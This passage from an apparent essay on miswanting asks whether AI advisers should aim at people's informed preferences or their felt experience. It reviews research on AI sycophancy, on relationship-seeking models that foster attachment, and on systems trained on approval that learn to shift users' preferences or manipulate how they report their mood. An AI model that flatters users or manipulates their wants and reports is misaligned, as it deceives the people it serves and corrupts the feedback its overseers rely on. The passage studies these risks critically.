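Their explanation is that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting a reward and for liking it. The wanting system relies on dopamine, and a reminder of the reward, such as a smell or a picture, can set it off. The best evidence comes from animals. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. The rats never sought food, but when researchers put sugar solution in their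 mouths, they made the same facial movements of enjoyment as other rats. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, but they didn't appear to enjoy it more.

Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people want rewards but not how much they like them. Robinson and Berridge also describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

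The best-known human cases are less convincing. In the 1960s, doctors implanted an electrode in the brain of a young man known as B-19. He eagerly pressed the button that stimulated it and protested when they took it away. Berridge and Aldridge argue that he wanted the stimulation without enjoying it, since the published accounts never quote him calling it pleasant. But his doctor reported "feelings of pleasure", and Berridge and Aldridge also call the information from such patients sparse and crude.

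The model needs another term, p (for pull), for wants of this kind, so that what a person does depends on w(H + e) + u + p. Correcting the forecast removes e but not p. Once the surveyor knows the truth about the two flats, the plain one scores 2 and the other scores 1. If photographs of the river give her a pull of 2 towards the other flat, its score rises to 3 and she will take it despite knowing all the facts.

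Whether that pull is part of her informed preference depends on the account. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it survived repeated, vivid exposure to the facts, and a strong pull might survive. The exposure could even strengthen it, because Robinson and Berridge note that vividly imagining a drug can trigger wanting in people who have become sensitive to it. Railton's account handles this case better, because his ideal adviser knows about the pull, asks what to want for the actual person, and can want the craving gone. An AI adviser should follow Railton here. Otherwise, it might treat a craving as a considered wish merely because information did not remove it.

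The advisor also has to understand the craving, which may be hard for anyone who is calm. In a study the Happier Lives Institute cites, smokers who had recently had nicotine underestimated how much they would value a cigarette later, compared with smokers who had gone without. A calm advisor could make the same mistake and recommend a plan that the person cannot keep to.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats cases where wanting and liking diverge as departures from the norm, which often involve artificial interference with dopamine or conditions such as addiction. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and think that many drug users never develop the sensitivity they describe. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* distinguishes sudden, cue-triggered wanting from wanting based on memories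 and expectations. The surveyor has wanted London for a year, for reasons she can state, so hers is probably mostly the second kind, which information can influence. An adviser should worry more about cue-triggered wanting when someone opens a betting app at midnight.

### Two groups who know what a colostomy is like

People who have lived a certain kind of life may disagree about how good it is, even though they seem the natural people to ask. In a colostomy, surgeons bring part of the bowel out through the abdomen, and waste collects in a bag. Some patients later have a second operation that restores normal function. For *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), Smith, Sherriff and colleagues surveyed 195 people who had had a colostomy, 100 of whom had since had it reversed, along with 567 members of the public.

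Researchers used the time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. Someone who thinks ten years with a colostomy are worth eight years in normal health gives the condition a value of 0.8. Former patients gave life with a colostomy a much lower value than current patients did, though both groups had experienced it.

The disagreement could affect which treatment an adviser recommends. Suppose, using invented figures, that a current patient says ten years with a colostomy are worth nine healthy years, and a former patient says they are worth seven. If an operation would restore normal function but leave eight years of life instead of ten, it is a bad choice by the current patient's valuation and a good one by the former patient's. An adviser that goes by what an informed person would choose has to decide which of the two is informed.

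Current and former patients have both lived with a colostomy and without one, so having experienced both is not a reason to side with the former patients. Each group is also relying on memory for the condition it is no longer in.

Former patients may remember life with a colostomy as worse than it was, as the transplant patients did with their lives before the operation. If so, their low ratings contain an error like a forecasting error, but about the past, and current patients are better informed. The title of *Misremembering colostomies?* suggests this explanation.

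Another explanation is possible, because the two groups may have had different experiences of living with a colostomy. People seem to adapt better to a permanent colostomy, so former patients could be right that their time with one was bad, and current patients could be right that theirs is tolerable. In that case H differs between the groups, and neither has made an error.

They may also differ in u. A time trade-off is a choice about how long to live, and people can care about privacy or their bodies for reasons other than how they feel day to day. A former patient might read her old diary, see that she was cheerful most of the time, and still give up two years of life to avoid returning to that condition. In that case, her lower rating would reflect her values, not an error that more information could correct.

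Current patients may understate how bad their condition is, but Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that patients in pain rated pain as worse than other people did, which is a reason to doubt that patients generally do this. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, argue that ratings also depend on how each person interprets the scale, and that it may be too simple to say that patients overrate a condition or that others underrate it. Differences in interpretation are less of a worry for the time trade-off, which is measured in years.

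The best evidence would come from following the same patients before and after a reversal and recording how they felt at the time. That could show whether former patients misremember, but not how much privacy should matter to them. The average for all patients also wouldn't be the right figure for everyone. A person facing a temporary colostomy should look at how people with temporary ones felt while they had them.

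### When information is enough

Full information removes a miswant if a false forecast is the only thing wrong with it, if the information includes how the person will really feel, and if the want weakens when the person corrects the forecast. The surveyor's choice of flat meets these conditions, and many refusals of small, favourable bets very likely do too.

Facts about circumstances are often not enough to correct these errors, though knowing somebody in the situation seems to help. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study by Schkade and Kahneman in which people who had never known a paraplegic guessed that paraplegics were in a good mood 32 per cent of the time, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 53 per cent. An adviser might therefore help the surveyor more by introducing her to three people who made the same move than by sending her another table of rents.

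Full information doesn't correct a desire that persists after a person's forecast of their feelings has changed, unless the ideal advisor is allowed to disregard it. It also doesn't give a single answer when well-informed people value the same condition differently, as the colostomy patients may. This second problem has little to do with miswanting, because it would remain even if everyone remembered and predicted their feelings perfectly. It resembles the disagreements among a person's several ideal selves.

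The surveyor may hear that London will probably not cure her flatness, believe it and still want to go. She may be thinking of her father's care, she may not have taken the news in, or she may feel drawn to London whatever she believes about it. Her adviser should respect the first reason, explain again in the second case and perhaps suggest a delay in the third, but she would tell it the same thing in all three.

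## Whether an AI system could learn the corrected target

Suppose the surveyor's adviser watches only her choices and ignores what she says. She chooses between the river flat and the plain one many times, at different rents. The adviser notices that she takes the river flat whenever its extra rent counts for no more than 6 points against it. As before, the points measure how much she minds her father losing the care that the extra rent would have paid for. At least four explanations fit this behaviour, and they call for different advice. The last two columns of the table show which flat an adviser should recommend if the extra rent counts for 4 points.

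| Explanation | Extra pleasure she expects | Extra pleasure she will get | Weight she gives to pleasure | Best by her informed preference | Best by her feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has an unusual taste for rivers | 6 | 6 | 1 | River | River |
| She overestimates how much she will enjoy the river | 6 | 3 | 1 | Plain | River |
| She cares a lot about her own pleasure | 3 | 3 | 2 | River | River |
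| She gets her forecasts backwards | 6 | −6 | 1 | Plain | Plain |

In every row, the pleasure she expects multiplied by its weight is 6, so at any given rent she behaves the same way under every explanation. The adviser therefore cannot learn by watching her, however long, whether she loves rivers or misjudges them. It needs to know this if it aims at her informed preference, because the right flat is different under the first two explanations. An adviser that counts only feelings can recommend the river flat under any of the first three.

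### What behaviour cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives how good each action is for the person in each situation. The planner, p, turns those rewards into a policy, π, which is what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's biases, including forecasting errors. The system observes only the policy and has to work out which planner and reward function produced it.

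Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces that policy. So even a system that could predict everything the surveyor will ever do could not rule out any goal. Whatever the system then does for her, it does at least half as badly as anything could when judged by some possible goal.

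Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that some of the shortest are absurd:

- the surveyor wants nothing at all and simply behaves this way;
- she wants exactly what she does at each moment, and never makes a mistake;
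- she wants the opposite of what she does, and always picks the worst option.

Each needs a description of her behaviour and a line or two more. A sensible explanation is longer because it also has to describe her biases. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which both her goals and her way of pursuing them are reversed. These results about simplicity are less secure than the first theorem because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, so the argument works only if such languages are excluded as unreasonable.

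The theorem is less discouraging for AI than it sounds, because it applies to a system that assumes nothing about people, and nobody reasons about people that way. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that observation alone could not have given them. These common-sense assumptions rule out absurd explanations, so a friend of the surveyor would never suspect that she gets all her forecasts backwards. A language model has presumably absorbed many of the same assumptions from human writing. But the friend might well be unable to tell whether the surveyor loves rivers or only thinks she will. Both explanations are ordinary, and they are the two that matter for miswanting.

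### Assuming a bias or measuring it

The usual way to break the tie is to assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from occasional random slips. This works badly when their mistakes are systematic. If the surveyor took a river flat five times in a row, a system that allowed only for random slips would conclude that she loves rivers.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built specific biases into the system's model of the person. In one example, a man sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way, having ignored a branch of the same shop closer to where he started. A system that assumed he was rational would infer that he prefers doughnuts. But because he ignored the closer branch, a system that allows for people giving in to immediate temptation can infer that he wanted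 the café all along.

A developer could treat forecasting errors similarly, by assuming that people get a fixed share of the pleasure they expect. The kidney patients got about three-fifths of the improvement they had predicted. If the adviser applies that figure to the surveyor, the 6 points she expects from the river become 3.6, which is less than the extra cost of 4, so it recommends the plain flat. If it assumes seven-tenths instead, the gain is 4.2 and it recommends the river flat. The adviser couldn't learn from any existing study which figure is right for flats. And if the surveyor already forecasts well, either correction would introduce an error.

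In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn a person's bias rather than assume it. They used simulated people with known biases. To help the system distinguish biases from goals, they either showed it some tasks in which it already knew the person's goal or had it start by assuming that people are close to rational. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. However, learning required an approximate model of planning, which lost more accuracy than the learning gained. They recommended combining learning with some of what is already known about human biases.

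For feelings, a record of what someone predicted and what they later felt serves the same purpose as a task with a known goal. Suppose the adviser asks the surveyor how much more she would enjoy the river flat, and she says 6. If she means it, this rules out the explanation that she expects only 3 and cares a lot about pleasure. But she could expect 6 because she has a taste for rivers or because she is misforecasting. To tell which, the adviser needs reports from people who also said 6 and then moved in. If they typically enjoyed the river flat only 3 points more, she is probably overestimating too. She pays up to 6 for an expected 6, so she gives pleasure a weight of 1, and with a correct forecast she would pay up to 3.

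This method still relies on assumptions that no one can prove from behaviour. People have to report their expectations and their feelings honestly and on the same scale, and they have to act on what they expect. The last assumption fails if something other than a forecast influences their choices. If the surveyor expects 4 points of extra pleasure, and photographs of the river increase her desire by another 2, she will still pay up to 6. The adviser would then infer that she gives pleasure a weight of 1.5, mistaking a craving for one of her values. An adviser that counts only feelings avoids this mistake because it doesn't infer her values from her choices.

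Neither adviser has reports about the option a person turned down. People who rent river flats may like rivers more than the surveyor does, so their reports could make the flat look better than it would be for her. Jobs in London are not assigned by lottery, as residences were at the American university, but an adviser could compare people who moved with people whose offers fell through at the last minute.

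### What a stranger can tell you

Reports from other people can help even without any forecasts. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and three colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him, and their predictions were more accurate. The dating experiment used forecasts from only 25 students, but a second experiment had the same result with 88 students, who predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them. In both experiments, people wrongly believed that information about the event itself would have helped them more than another person's report.

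This is encouraging for an adviser, which could collect far more reports than any one person hears. Still, the events lasted minutes, and the strangers were students much like the people making the predictions. A report from a single man of 24 who moved to London for the nightlife would tell the surveyor much less. She may also dismiss the evidence, as the students did, because her own idea of life in London feels more informative than other people's reports.

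A stranger's report of how the event felt is all that an adviser aiming at feelings needs. An adviser aiming at informed preference would use the same report to correct her forecast, but would also have to find out how much the feeling matters to her compared with her father's care.

### Testing language models as forecasters

A language model has learned from a vast number of accounts of jobs, moves and break-ups, so it might stand in for a crowd of strangers. Suominen (2026), in *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*, compared GPT-4's predictions of the emotions that 354 videos and 300 pictures arouse with ratings from 519 people. The ratings covered 48 emotions and other qualities of feeling, and GPT-4's closely matched people's. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may well do better.

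In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) set a task closer to the surveyor's question. They gave four leading models written profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries and compared the models' estimates of well-being with the people's own reports. The paper's subtitle mentions both validation and "misestimation".

A model could pass both tests and still be no better than the surveyor at forecasting her feelings. People are already good at predicting how an event will feel while they are paying attention to it, and watching a video is roughly that situation. Estimating well-being from a profile requires judging how satisfied somebody is now, rather than how much a move would change that. In a direct test, researchers would ask people who were about to move to predict their moods over the coming year, have a model make the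 same predictions from the same information, and then sample how the people actually felt.

A model might share people's mistakes about an experience because much of the writing about it comes from people who have only imagined it. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study in which people with a chronic illness rated their happiness at an average of 5.9 out of nine, close to the healthy participants' 6.3. The healthy participants had guessed 3.9 for life with such an illness. A model that learned about illness mainly from healthy writers might guess a similar number. Training it on reports that people made during the experience should help, and developers could check whether it does.

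### What chatbot users want and what they choose

If models learn from users' ratings, it matters whether users give high ratings to what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other exceeded 23 per cent. They then examined a random sample of 50 conversations with models. Twelve of the models' answers made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most errors.

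Two cases are far too few to show that people in general prefer inaccurate answers. Users were not always aware of the errors, so the two who chose badly may have wanted the truth and failed to recognise it. That would be a mistake about facts rather than a wrong forecast of their feelings. An adviser that aimed at informed preference could correct it fairly easily, because a user who asks for the truth would presumably reject an answer on learning that it was false. Satisfying everyone who asks for truthfulness is harder, because some users meant expert consensus and others wanted views that experts reject.

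The evidence on flattery is much stronger. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When given posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

They followed this with three experiments on 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. People who got flattering replies became more convinced they were right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined disputes and 25 per cent in the real ones. They also became less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28, 21 and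 10 per cent. Telling people the reply came from an AI system did not reduce the effect, and neither did a more machine-like style.

People nevertheless trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated its replies 9 per cent higher for quality, according to an earlier version of the paper published under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A company that trained a model on such ratings would teach it to flatter.

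These experiments are strong evidence against using immediate approval as a target, but they provide little evidence about miswanting. Cheng and colleagues did not ask people how they expected the advice to make them feel, or find out months later whether the friendship had survived. Someone who enjoys being told they are right got the feeling they wanted. The harm may come later, or it may fall on the other person in the dispute, in which case it might not affect either the user's feelings or their informed preference.

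### Four weeks with a friendly model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed users long enough to see their reactions change. They adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

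After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions as 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen slightly and ratings of the colder ones had risen. A company that collected ratings only after the first conversation would have estimated the lasting appeal of friendliness at nearly three times its actual size.

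Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. People in all groups became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points, but they made no detectable difference to emotional or social health compared with the colder versions. They improved mood slightly more right after a conversation, but this advantage faded over the month.

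Kirk and colleagues describe the overall pattern as wanting and liking diverging. Among individuals, 23 per cent came to want the model more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. They measured wanting by how sad people felt at the end of conversations, which is only a rough sign of it. Sadness rose most in the last week, when people were about to lose the model, and someone can be sad to finish something without craving more of it.

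Participants in the experiment were not asked to predict how much they would enjoy the model, so the results cannot show that their forecasts were wrong. The experiment is closer to the case in which people feel a pull that a better forecast might not remove. Developers can still use its method with either target. They can assign versions at random, keep surveying people for a month, and compare later reports with first ratings to measure how far early approval misleads.

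### When people expect too little

People can also underestimate how much a chatbot will help them. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people predicted how lonely they would feel after talking to a friendly chatbot for 15 minutes. The 54 people in the analysis predicted an average of 43.6 on a 100-point scale but reported 34.5 afterwards. People who instead talked to another person predicted their loneliness fairly accurately.

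A second experiment lasted a week. One group of 246 people imagined talking to the chatbot every day and predicted that each conversation would reduce their loneliness by 4.4 points. Another 314 people actually talked to it, and their loneliness fell by 5.9 points. The difference was not statistically significant on any single day and is clear only when the researchers combine all seven. Participants in both experiments were members of the public recruited through online research services, so the results do not show how well regular users of companion apps forecast their feelings.

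These results are a reason not to correct every forecast downwards. An adviser that applied the kidney patients' three-fifths to the predicted 4.4 points would have expected a benefit of 2.6, which is less than half the real one and less accurate than people's own forecasts. The results are also more consistent with the four-week experiment than they seem. Each conversation may relieve loneliness for an hour while a month of them does little for a person's health, and an adviser that asked only about the hour would miss the weak long-term effect.

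### How a system that disagrees can help

A system can serve a user well without ranking the options as the user does. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that shortlist options for a person to choose from. In the paper's example, Alice truly prefers the first of three routes, then the second, then the third. When she chooses alone, she confuses the first two one time in ten and takes the second, so she gets the best route 90 per cent of the time.

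Suppose a map shows her only two routes. A map that ranked routes by her true preferences would show her the first and second, and she would still confuse them one time in ten. A map that wrongly ranked the third route above the second would show her the first and third. She never confuses those, so she would always take the best route. This mistake helps because it differs from hers and leaves the best route available. A different mistake, such as leaving out the first route, would hurt her.

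Alice's error is random, unlike the surveyor's. If she always overrated the second route, the shortlist would help her even more, because she would always get the best route instead of never getting it. But the shortlist would do this by hiding the route she would have chosen. To do this deliberately, a system would have to be sure that she was wrong about the second route and didn't just have an unusual taste for it. The example therefore shows that a system can do better than copy a person's choices, but it doesn't show how the system could find out which choices are mistakes.

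### Why later approval is an unsafe check

Instead of relying on this inference, the developer could ask the surveyor in a year whether the advice was good. Her answer would be useful evidence about whether the adviser's forecasts were right. But if the developer also trains the adviser to get good answers, the adviser is rewarded for anything that improves them. It could recommend the better city, but it could also change what she wants from a city or how she fills in the questionnaire.

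*Constructive Alignment* argues that if a system's only goal is to satisfy the preferences people express, nothing in that goal distinguishes respecting those preferences from shaping them. The four-week experiment shows that such shaping can happen quickly. People who used the relationship-seeking versions came to want more AI companionship and moved 14 points toward seeing their model as a friend rather than a tool. They also became about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief, or on the desire for companionship, a month later.

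In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues extended the mathematics of reinforcement learning to include changing preferences. Most methods assume that a person's preferences are fixed and that the system can't affect them. In Carroll's model, the system's actions can change preferences as well as circumstances, so one action can change both the surveyor's city and what she cares about. Suppose she at first rates life in Aberdeen at 6 and life in London at 4. An adviser praises London every day for a year, after which she rates London at 8 and Aberdeen at 3. Moving to London is a loss of 2 by her original preferences but a gain of 5 by her later ones.

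Learning more about her would not show which preferences the adviser should have used. According to *Constructive Alignment*, Carroll and colleagues showed that each common training method makes this choice implicitly. Methods that learn from a person's behaviour favour the preferences the person started with. Training on ratings favours the preferences the person has after using the system, and recommendation systems favour whatever engages the person at the time. They also considered a cautious rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences in question. The adviser could not recommend London under this rule, because her original preferences count against it. The rule is very safe because it always allows doing nothing, but it would often stop a system from helping at all.

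*Constructive Alignment* would let a system shift people's preferences, but only so far and so fast compared with a baseline, such as the effect a human tutor would have. The system could not make their factual errors worse, and people would have to endorse the result. The last condition is weak by itself, because a system that has changed what someone wants has also changed what they will endorse. The proposal therefore depends mostly on the limit on influence. The paper gives no figures for this limit, and a single figure would treat all large changes alike, including justified ones. If the surveyor learned that she had been unhappy for years because she disliked surveying, she might rightly change her mind about nearly everything.

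Changed wants are less of a problem for an adviser whose target is how people feel. If a year of encouragement makes the surveyor enjoy London more than she would have enjoyed Aberdeen, a hedonist can count that as a success. This makes the target easier to define, but it also permits a lot of influence that most people would resent.

Changed reports are a problem for both advisers, but more so for the one that aims at feelings, because reports are nearly all it has to go on. It might learn to ask the surveyor about her mood after dinner and never on the train, or convince her that contented people give high scores. Developers could guard against some of this by having a separate organisation collect the reports at random times and keep them from the adviser. This would help less if the adviser has changed how she understands the question, since she will give the same answer whoever asks.

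### Which target is easier to learn

Overall, felt experience is easier to learn than informed preference, though not on every count.

| Difficulty | Aiming at informed preference | Aiming at feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Many goals fit the same behaviour | Serious, because the system must separate forecasts, values and cravings | Slight, because it can ask people how they feel |
| Forecasting errors vary from person to person | Can change the advice whenever the real gain is close to the cost | Changes the advice only if it changes which option feels best |
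| Nobody reports on the option they turned down | Serious | Equally serious |
| The system changes what people want | Serious, because it is unclear which wants to consult | Slight in theory, though it permits heavy influence |
| The system changes what people report | Serious | More serious, because there is little other evidence |

The greatest advantage of aiming at feelings is still that developers can check forecasts against people's later reports. They can't check an informed preference against the choices of fully informed people, because no such people exist, but they can study people who are better informed. A developer could tell a randomly chosen half of people with job offers how earlier movers had felt, and see how many in each half accept. If 60 in every 100 accept without the information and 45 accept with it, the information has reduced acceptances by about 15 per 100 people.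 The developer should repeat the test with several fair presentations of the information.

An adviser can do something similar with one person. The surveyor doesn't know how she will feel next spring, but she knows better than any collection of strangers how much her father's care matters to her, and the adviser can ask her about that after giving her the forecast. Her answer may be wrong or incomplete, but it is much better evidence of what she values than her choice of flat, and the adviser can get it on the night of the offer.
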